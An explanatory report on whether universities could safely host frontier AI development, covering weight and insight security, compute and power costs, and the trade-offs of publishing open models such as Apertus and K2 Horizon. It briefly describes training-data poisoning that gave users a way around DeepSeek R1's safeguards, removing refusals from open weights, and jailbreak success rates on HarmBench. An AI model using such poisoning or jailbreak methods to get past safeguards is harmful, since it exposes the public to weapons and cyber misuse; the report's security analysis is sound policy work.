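# Could universities safely host frontier AI development?

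## What would hosting frontier AI development involve for a university?

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best models that exist when it is developed. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now build nearly all of them. Universities did much of the early science, and since the companies overtook them, academics and policy researchers have repeatedly proposed bringing some frontier work back under academic or public control. A university that hosted this work would provide or oversee the place where a model is developed, and would be responsible for what happened to the model there. Frontier models are worth stealing, and whether a university could protect one from theft, leaks and misuse depends on how developers build it and what needs guarding. It also depends on what "a university" means in the arrangement, which can be anything from a professor's research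 group to a weapons laboratory under government contract.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first gather text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and train small trial models to find out which designs are worth training at full size. The main training run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. During the run, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it.

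The run produces a raw base model. Developers then train it further by showing it worked examples, or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good answers, and they alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Recent gains in ability have come more from this later stage, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, than from making models bigger. Finally, developers connect the model to filters, tools and a user interface and put it to use, sometimes only among their own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know especially little about this internal use.

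A host therefore has something to protect well before the public hears of a model, and for as long as anyone uses it. Developers need not own the computers they train on. Some already use computers that belong to specialised providers, so the developer, the site owner and the computer operator can be three separate organisations.

### What a host has to guard

The obvious target for a thief is the model's weights, a set of files that would let the thief run the finished model without any monitoring the developer applies to ordinary users. The 2026 blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the strongest current models, in malicious hands, could speed up cyberattacks or even contribute to a novel pandemic. Because some thieves are harder to keep out than others, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, graded protection in five Security Levels, from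 SL1 (stops amateurs) to SL5 (stops top-priority operations by the most capable states). The blog post places the AI companies at roughly SL3, which is good enough against criminal gangs and insiders but not against better-resourced attackers. It is fair to compare a university's security with that of these companies rather than with perfect security.

Algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They can't be locked in one place because they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. The RAND team counted 44 routes of attack. Losing an insight can erase a developer's lead over a rival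 and make dangerous capabilities cheaper for someone else to develop, although it doesn't give anyone a finished model.

A university would need to guard its data and computers against tampering as well as theft. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and this gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Pliny was one person working from outside, and someone with access to the training computers would presumably find tampering easier.

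Insiders are therefore a particular concern. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access will steal, leak or sabotage the work, willingly or under pressure. A hostile state that cannot break into a network may find it easier to recruit or threaten someone who already has a password. Carelessness can do similar damage. For example, a doctoral student could leak a clever training method by explaining it to a friend at a conference, where such conversations are normal.

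### Four hosting arrangements

In a *campus laboratory*, faculty, staff and students develop the model inside ordinary departments. Much of modern AI came from such laboratories. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) gives the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that a University of Toronto group built in 2012.

In a *tenant facility*, the university provides the site and buildings, and an outside body controls the secured computers. The University of Michigan is planning something close to this with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, though for scientific computing and not for frontier AI. In November 2026 its regents voted 7–1 to approve construction spending on a $1.25 billion centre in Ypsilanti Township (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*).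 Los Alamos will be a tenant there (Nissen, 2026, *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback*). According to the university's project page, 240,000 square feet will be for federal research, some of it classified, and about 50,000 will be in a separate building for open academic work. The landlord takes on financial risk in such a deal. The university expects to pay $220 million itself and to arrange financing for $630 million more. According to its project page, it also expects $300 million from Los Alamos, but the university's president has told a member of Congress that the laboratory has not committed any funds (Giella, 2026).

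A *separate institute* is a university-owned laboratory with its own staff, site and security rules, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. The Arc Institute, which works in biology, is similar, but universities are its partners rather than its owners. BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* describes it as a $650 million philanthropic venture in partnership with Stanford, UCSF and UC Berkeley. Its researchers hold renewable eight-year appointments, and it developed Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, with the chipmaker Nvidia.

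In the last arrangement, the *managed national laboratory*, the government owns the laboratory and a university, or a company the university partly owns, runs it under contract. Stanford, for example, runs the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California for the US Department of Energy.

Academic departments have less control over building access, networks and hiring at a managed national laboratory than at a campus laboratory. The managed laboratory also provides fewer of the benefits people hope to gain by involving a university.

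### Why anyone wants universities to do it

The fullest statement of the academic case is a brief that Klyman, Bao and their co-authors wrote for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models than anyone else. In 2023 they produced 15, while companies produced 51. By 2025 the companies' share had passed 90 per cent, according to a figure from Stanford's AI Index that Klosowski (2026) cites in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. The biggest reason for this shift is computing power, and Klyman and colleagues concede that no university can now build a system on a par with industry's.

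Klyman and colleagues think this matters for several reasons. Academic researchers can follow a question for years without a product deadline, and they say many of the field's breakthroughs came from work with no immediate commercial use. Students who cannot get near a frontier system at university go to a company to learn how one works. In 2011 new AI PhDs were as likely to choose academia as industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent went to industry. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, adds that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Klyman and colleagues also object to a handful of companies holding the best models, the largest data centres and the top talent while lobbying hard on the rules. They argue that well-resourced universities could act as more neutral arbiters.

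As a remedy, they ask for more public money, larger research teams with new rules on credit and tenure, and new government-backed academic institutions to provide "a public option for safe and trustworthy AI". The federal government has shown some interest in a bigger academic role. In October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities that will build and share large computers for scientific research, according to *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026).

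These reasons don't all support hosting equally well. The worry about concentrated power directly supports adding another developer. Independent scrutiny is a weaker reason to host, since academics could examine companies' models if the companies gave them enough access, and a university with its own frontier model would be a less neutral judge. Training students means letting them work on the model, which a security officer would want to limit. Klyman and colleagues do not discuss how their institutions would keep a model from being stolen, although two of the precedents they name, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, are nuclear weapons laboratories.

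Security is much more central to Belfield's (2025) proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which dates from September 2024. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wants the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies to pool their money, build a shared computing cluster and train frontier models on it. The partners would start with a pilot, enlarge it if it went well, and might eventually fold the remaining private and national projects into it. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and a lead contractor, because frontier AI has military uses and rivals will try to steal it. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community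 would run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

Belfield ranks this partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding adversarial races. It comes second on security, behind the national project and ahead of companies, and last on feasibility. The rankings are one scholar's judgement in an unsettled debate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also leans towards an international project, but warns that more participants could make information security harder.

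Belfield does not include universities among the alternatives because the costs are "beyond the budgets of academia". This rules out a university funding its own frontier model, but leaves open whether one could house or manage a model that governments pay for. Particle accelerators also outgrew university budgets, as Belfield recounts, and university physicists kept doing much of the science at the shared laboratories that followed.

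### The case for keeping universities open

There is a serious argument that universities should stay out of this. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford HAI, argues that open science is a public good because sharing results lets other researchers build on them and avoid repeating the work. It traces modern AI to this openness. In the 1980s, researchers openly shared back-propagation, the method that lets a network learn from its errors. Public collections such as ImageNet gave everyone the same test, and free software libraries spread new techniques to students and start-ups within months. Companies are now sharing less. Google DeepMind holds some papers back for six months, and Meta has cut the research unit it founded in the spirit of academic science. On this view, universities should carry on the open tradition because they do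 not answer to shareholders.

The directors propose a network of university centres across several continents that share data, computing, models and staff, which is very different from a guarded site. In *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*, a separate submission to the White House science office, Bommasani, Etchemendy and colleagues ask that federal money for AI carry a requirement to make software and datasets openly available. Fei-Fei Li, one of the institute's directors, is an author of that submission, the essay and the 2024 brief. The best-known advocates of an academic role at the frontier therefore mostly have an open one in mind, so a university that keeps a model secret can't rely on their authority.

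Secrecy would affect working conditions as well as publication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights from the most capable states would require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Belfield describes staff working in small windowless rooms without personal devices, answering questions about finances, sex and drugs, and needing permission to attend conferences abroad. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research even at companies. At a university, they would also affect people who need publications to get a degree or a job. Closed groups can also reinforce their own mistakes. Belfield partly blames secrecy for the false American alarms over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" during the Cold War, and suggests strong whistleblower protection and outside oversight as partial remedies. If outsiders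 cannot check the work, a university loses much of its supposed advantage over a company as a host.

Defenders of hosting can reply that one closed building does not close a university, and that keeping a model secret withholds nothing from the public if a company would otherwise have kept it secret. The University of Michigan's plan, with separate classified and open buildings, relies on this kind of division. The university promises neighbours guards and badged doors as well as the "accessible, collaborative nature of a university setting", but it is not obvious that the classified building can have both. People move between buildings and take what they know with them, and a closed laboratory would compete with the open departments for the same researchers. The objection is strongest for a laboratory on campus, where secret work and teaching would happen side by side. A laboratory miles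 away with its own staff would disturb the university far less, but it would also train fewer of the university's students, and scholars there would learn less from it.

### What a host would need

Under any of the four arrangements, the university and its partners would between them need:

- chips, electricity and money for the main training run, for the experiments before it and for the use of the model afterwards;
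- protection for the weights, from the first saved copy onward, that matches the thieves likely to come after them;
- protection for algorithmic insights in code, in documents and in conversation;
- safeguards against tampering with the training data, the computers and the model itself;
- authority to screen the people who work on the model, to limit what each of them can reach and to withdraw access;
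- control over who uses the finished model and for what, including the host's own staff;
- compliance with AI laws and with export law, which in the United States can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague on campus as an export to that colleague's country.

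## Could a university get enough computing power?

No American university has computing power on the scale that frontier developers use, and the gap is growing. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a GPU chip that companies have bought in huge numbers to train large models. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the resources going into AI, provides the best public estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover all the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running finished models.

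| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because most of these companies disclose little. Only one of them, OpenAI, has published its electrical capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

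The largest academic supercomputer in the United States is Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin's Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). According to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026), it has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, and opened to early users on 17 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which describes SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, counts 110,000 Blackwell chips as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. At that rate, Horizon has the computing power of around 10,000 H100s. A year earlier, SpaceXAI had about 60 times as much and OpenAI about 170 times as much.

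A university would not need to close all of that gap, because roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving its products to around a billion people, which a university would not have to do. But the other half is still more than 80 times Horizon's capacity. Scientists across the country also compete for time on Horizon through peer review, and its first users include teams that simulate galaxies, earthquakes and viruses.

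Most universities have far less computing power. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 leading universities before Horizon opened. It found that university computing capacity grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years, those rates multiply capacity by about 2, 6 and 18 respectively. The figures are rough, since the survey also reports that the national laboratories double their capacity every 18 months, which would be about 59% a year. The order of the three is more credible than the exact rates. For the leading AI companies, 78% is much too low, since OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

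### How long would a frontier training run take?

Training a model means carrying out an enormous number of additions and multiplications, so a simple division gives the time it takes:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of GPUs × operations per second per GPU × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. If each GPU can do 2.5×10¹⁵ operations per second and utilisation is 35%, Horizon's 4,000 GPUs would complete 3.5×10¹⁸ operations per second. A run of 5×10²⁶ operations would then take about 143 million seconds, or four and a half years. A machine with 100,000 of the same GPUs would take 66 days.

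The size of the run comes from Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), whose training run is the largest in Epoch AI's public summary of its findings. The chip speed is also reasonable. An H100 can do just under 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training, and a Blackwell chip can do the work of about 2.5 H100s. TACC's guide gives a figure twice as high, probably because it assumes the chip skips zeros, a shortcut that ordinary training rarely uses.

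Other assumptions change the estimate, but Horizon would still be too slow. If TACC's higher speed figure were right, or if the developers trained the model with less precise 8-bit numbers, the run would take a little over two years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, which implies utilisation above 35% and would take Horizon 2.8 years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main part of training, and at 15% Horizon would need more than ten years.

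Developers have probably passed Grok 4 already. The blog post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3×10²⁷ operations, and *My picture of the present in AI* arrives at a similar number by estimating how many chips a company could have spared for three months. Both are outsiders' estimates. With the chip speed and utilisation of the main example, the times are:

| GPUs | GPT-4 (2.1×10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5×10²⁶) | Mythos 5, outside estimate (1.3×10²⁷) |
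|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Horizon) | 69 days | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| 10,000 | 28 days | 1.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 66 days | 172 days |

So Horizon could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about ten weeks if everyone else stopped using it. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4 is imprecise, but the result shows that academic machines are of some use for large models, though several years behind the frontier.

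A university could not make up for limited computing power by letting a training run go on for years. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, competitors would be using more than a thousand times as much by the time Horizon finished training a model it started now. A rival who waited for better chips and methods could start later and still finish first, so Epoch AI expects that developers cannot keep lengthening their runs indefinitely.

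### The final run is the smaller part of the work

The arithmetic so far assumes that the university knows exactly which model to train, but developers find that out by experiment. They train small trial models, generate artificial training data, test ideas that fail, and build models they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on computing for research and development with their spending on the final training runs of released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which are both Chinese companies.

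The OpenAI figure relies on an estimate of about $5 billion in research computing for the year. The other two companies disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate what the final runs cost. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. The percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of the arithmetic is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

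A budget that covered only the final training run would be several times too small. Epoch AI estimates that the computing for Grok 4's training cost about $490 million. If a run like that made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of a developer's spending on research computing, the total would be between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion. This estimate is crude because the percentages cover all the models released in a year, not a single model, but it gives a better idea of what a university would need to spend.

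Skipping the experiments is risky. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, argues that developers need them to be sure of their methods before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 may be an example. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors, and some observers suspect that the methods used to train it were less refined.

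A rich university or a group of them could afford the research computing to develop a good model some distance behind the best, but that is a different goal from hosting frontier development. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Companies behind the frontier can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave and avoid dead ends. This approach also partly depends on methods a university might not want to use. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train its own. The evidence also doesn't show that followers always save on experiments, since Z.ai devoted about the same share of its research computing spending to final runs as OpenAI did.

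### Power, buildings and people

The first phase of Colossus 2 is a good guide to what the 66-day machine would cost, because it had about 110,000 GPUs of the right kind. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment could draw 239 megawatts and that the whole phase cost $9.1 billion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computing, is investing "over $400 million" in Horizon. Even the centre that the University of Michigan is planning with Los Alamos would cost about a seventh as much as that first phase. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, at a total cost of $35.8 billion.

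Electricity would be a problem long before a university reached that size. TACC put Horizon's new 20-megawatt data centre at a commercial site in Round Rock, Texas, rather than on campus. The data-centre company Sabey is building that site up to a total of 85 megawatts, which could power only about a third of the first phase of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, which Horizon's data centre would take 21 months to use at full load. European universities with larger machines face the same problem. Alps, the supercomputer that ETH Zurich runs for Swiss researchers, was eighth on the June 2025 list of the world's fastest computers and drew about 7 megawatts.

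Companies also build faster than universities are used to. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had its first cluster running by October. To get power in time, it installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. A public university would probably find that decision harder to explain to its board and neighbours.

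A university could perhaps train one frontier model on a one-off grant, but to stay at the frontier it would need a grant at least as large every year or two. Shu and colleagues report that universities replace their computers every three to five years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would rise about 35-fold in three years, so a university that bought a record-breaking machine would be far behind by the time it replaced it.

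Universities also struggle to keep the people who run such machines. According to the survey, junior system administrators at major research universities stay for a median of 18 months, because cloud companies and national laboratories pay more. The survey also cites a forecast that North America will be short of 2,500 to 3,000 supercomputing specialists by 2030. These staff maintain ordinary research clusters. Engineers who can keep 100,000 GPUs working on one job are rarer, and they could work for the companies in the table above.

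### Could a university rent or share?

A university could rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. It would then not have to build data centers or find electricity for them, and it would avoid much of the risk that its chips become obsolete.

Renting would not make the computing cheap. The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 already corresponds to a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. A leading developer's total bills are much larger. A SpaceX securities filing, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites, though either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can justify such a contract because customers pay for its models. A university that kept its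 model for research would not have that income. If it sold access to pay the rent, it would be running an AI company.

Some companies offer academics easier terms, but only on a smaller scale. In late 2024 Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 Trainium chips, its own AI processors, for university laboratories and other researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* treats 300,000 second-generation Trainium chips as equal to 200,000 H100s, so the cluster would be equivalent to at most about 27,000 H100s. That is more than Horizon has, but many groups have to share it. Google gives academics free time on more than 1,000 of its own chips if they share their findings openly, which would be awkward for a model that the university had to keep secret.

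Universities can also pool their money. Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts and Yale jointly own a computing centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, funded with $165 million from the universities and from state and federal government. Sharing it has saved each of them from building its own. But each university keeps its own section of the computers and lends out what is idle, whereas a frontier run needs nearly all of a site's chips to work on one job for months. Shu and colleagues also warn that partners with different replacement schedules can leave one of them with ageing equipment. Money is a larger obstacle, since twenty consortia of that size would together have raised $3.3 billion, about a third of what the first phase of Colossus 2 cost.

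The survey describes joining scattered machines over the internet as more promising. Its example is INTELLECT-2, a model trained partly on a mixture of ordinary GPUs in different places. The machines generate practice attempts at their own pace, and training can continue if some drop out, so universities could contribute otherwise idle chips. But INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, and the example concerns the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It is weak evidence that campuses could carry out the main training run of a much bigger model this way. They would also be sending parts of a valuable model to many computers under different management.

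Public programmes mostly aim to give more people some access to computing power. The National AI Research Resource, which the NSF began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on computers and cloud services that government agencies and companies contribute. It is useful for studying models and training modest ones, but it divides its pool among hundreds of projects, while a frontier run needs a great deal of computing power for one. California's CalCompute might eventually concentrate more in one place. A 2025 state law set up a consortium to design this public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and asked for a report by January 2027. The cluster is still far from operating, and the law left its funding to be settled later.

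### Solstice and Equinox

The only public plan that comes near the required size is at Argonne National Laboratory, a federal laboratory near Chicago with close ties to the University of Chicago. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced two machines there in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle: Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. The department said one of their uses would be training frontier models for open science. Under the worked example's assumptions, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 22 months on Equinox and 66 days on Solstice.

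Neither Equinox nor Solstice seems to be running yet. Nvidia (2025) expected Equinox in the first half of 2026. Around the middle of that year, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both machines as "in the planning stages", and the laboratory's computing facility described them as in "early stages of development". When Lux opened in November 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) called it the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that also includes Equinox and Solstice. Solstice is unlikely to appear quickly because it would need about 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. When complete, it would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what SpaceXAI was using in December 2025.

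It is also unclear how much say a university would have. The Department of Energy describes "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", and Argonne plans to keep both machines on its own campus. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear who is paying for Solstice and what research it is for, and thinks Oracle will run Equinox as part of its cloud. A university team would presumably have to apply for time on Solstice like anyone else. Argonne's director says the partners are preparing thousands of researchers to use the two machines, and a frontier training run would keep them all off the larger one for more than two months, not counting experiments.

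## Would publishing the model remove the security problem?

A university that published a model's weights would no longer have to guard them. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba already release open-weight models, which anyone may download. Several universities go further and publish the training data, code and records of the training run. They call the result a fully open model.

### What universities have published

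ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,800 languages. Training took about 6.7×10²⁴ operations over several months, on up to 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer. Horizon, the Texas supercomputer, could do the same work in roughly three weeks. The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). It consists of the same two models, trained further, and can also handle images and audio.

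Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, published K2-V2 in December 2025 and K2 Horizon in September 2026. K2 Horizon, which is unrelated to the Texas machine, is a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, so it costs much less to train than its size suggests. The institute that built it has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (MBZUAI, 2026), which makes it more like a separate organization than a campus laboratory.

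| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Grok 4's training was larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7×10²⁴ | 74 times |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | about 5×10²⁴ | about 100 times |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | July 2026 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | about 7.1×10²⁴ | about 70 times |
| K2 Horizon, largest model | September 2026 | 375 billion (23 billion in use) | 17 trillion | about 2.4×10²⁴ | about 200 times |

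The token counts come from the developers, in *K2-V2* (2025), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The original Apertus's developers estimated its operation count. The other three operation counts are rough calculations that multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens, then by six. This common rule of thumb would give 6.3×10²⁴ operations for the original Apertus and about 9×10²⁴ for all six K2 Horizon models together.

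Stanford's Marin project is smaller but even more open. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs as well as its code and data. The project trained its largest published model, the 32-billion-parameter Marin 32B, on Google's TPU chips. The first phase alone covered more than two trillion tokens. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. Another Stanford project trained a model called PSI-32B on 192 H100s and was evaluating it by mid-2026, according to Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*.

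Apertus, K2 Horizon and Marin all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. People who download Apertus 1.5 must also give an email address and accept an acceptable use policy.

None of these was a frontier model when it came out. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". K2-V2 outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and came close to a larger Qwen model.

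K2 Horizon seems to have come closer to the frontier. On one test of tool use, it beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and nearly matched another. It was weakest in expert-level science. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 47 on its general index, 30 points more than its predecessor. That is fast progress, but MBZUAI built the model to compete with leading open-weight models, which are easier to match than the best models overall.

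These projects show that universities can train large models competently. They provide very little evidence about whether a university could keep one secret, because the developers meant to publish from the start and organised the work accordingly. About 100 people from ten institutions worked on Apertus. Its engineers could change the software on their part of Alps without going through the centre's system staff, and could delay critical updates there while the rest of the machine received them. During Marin's run, outsiders watched the training curve and commented on its sudden jumps. These practices are sensible for an open project, but a security officer at a closed one would probably forbid most of them.

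### The case for publishing

*K2-V2* argues for openness on scientific grounds. It says that as frontier models have improved, companies have stopped disclosing the details of how they make them. Researchers who test a new training method on somebody else's model often get inconsistent results, probably because they can't see what data the model learned from earlier. With the full data and the intermediate versions, they can trace a behaviour back to its source. The paper adds that even an open model teaches researchers little about advanced abilities if it is weak, which is an argument for publishing models as close to the frontier as possible.

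Apertus is a good example of what researchers can learn this way. Its developers planted passages from old books in the training data, repeated some of them up to 128 times, and then checked whether the models could recite them. Of 10,672 passages, the models recited 22 largely word for word, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The developers traced this to web pages in the training data that contained more copies of these works. Slightly different line breaks in those copies had stopped the developers' method for preventing memorisation from working. Anyone can repeat the test, because the planted passages are public too.

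Publication also lets people use a model without depending on the company or university that made it. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate government documents, some of them too sensitive to send to a commercial provider. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, and told Ibrahim that it chose the model partly because it could see exactly what data the model was trained on.

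Once a university publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to protect them from theft or screen doctoral students before letting them work on the model. Publication can also ease export restrictions. The university would still have to protect its algorithmic insights unless it published its code and methods too.

### The case against

A university cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community lead knows of more than a hundred versions derived from it. The project already has a mild form of this problem with personal data. When someone asks for their information to be deleted, the developers update their filters and release new weights, and they "strongly advise" users to download the new version every six months. That works for users who care about privacy law, but someone who had found a dangerous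 ability in an old version would keep it.

Publication also weakens the safeguards inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train that refusal away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge this about Apertus, so they did not try to make it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and left that to filters that users may add. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes weapons and cybercrime, the larger Apertus model complied with 10% of plain requests and 36% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Several widely used open-weight models scored about as badly or worse.

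Full openness makes the security problem worse, because a malicious user may be able to start from a version of the model that never had safeguards instead of having to remove them. The Apertus team published the base model from before the later training, and MBZUAI published K2 Horizon's training code and versions of the model from every stage. Scientists can use the same files to study how safeguards develop.

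Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less from the model if its safeguards fail. The Apertus team filtered its data before training, partly for this reason, but the filters it describes removed personal information, toxic text and pages whose owners had opted out, which would leave most material on virology and computer security in place. A stricter filter might help with biology, though a determined user could supply some of the missing material. It seems less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skills as repairing it.

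How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The Apertus team tested the finished models by hand on topics such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and found nothing that it thought justified delaying the release. Spot-testing by the developers is limited evidence, but the finding is plausible for a model two years behind the frontier. K2 Horizon is more capable, but MBZUAI could point to four other open-weight models from about the same time, most of them larger. A criminal who wanted an open model already had several to choose from, so adding one more probably made little difference.

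That defence works only for models behind the best open ones. A university that published a true frontier model would give everyone abilities that nobody could previously download. If those abilities could help someone carry out cyberattacks or start a pandemic, the first public release matters most. Supporters can reasonably reply that, in computer security, defenders could also use the model to find and fix weaknesses, but attackers would get it on the same day, and fixes take time to reach hospitals and power companies. Giving defenders access first would help, but the university would have to keep the weights secret in the meantime. In biology, defences could take much longer to put in place, because a vaccine takes far more work to deliver than a software update.

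### What would still need protection

Even if the university intends to publish the model, it has a valuable secret until the release. The Apertus team saved its model thousands of times during training, once every 250 steps, so that it could recover from crashes. A copy from late in training would be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. The weights of the largest K2 Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. A thief who stole a model a month before its release would gain only a month's head start. But the university might decide after testing that the model is too dangerous to publish, and the thief would already have it.

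The internal versions can also be more useful to a criminal than the public one. MBZUAI made its largest model by training five specialist versions, in fields such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and merging them. According to *K2-Horizon*, the merged model kept most of each specialist's gains, so a specialist may be somewhat better than the merged model in its own field. A frontier developer might well train such a specialist in computer security. A staff member could then misuse it without stealing it, before anyone outside knew it existed.

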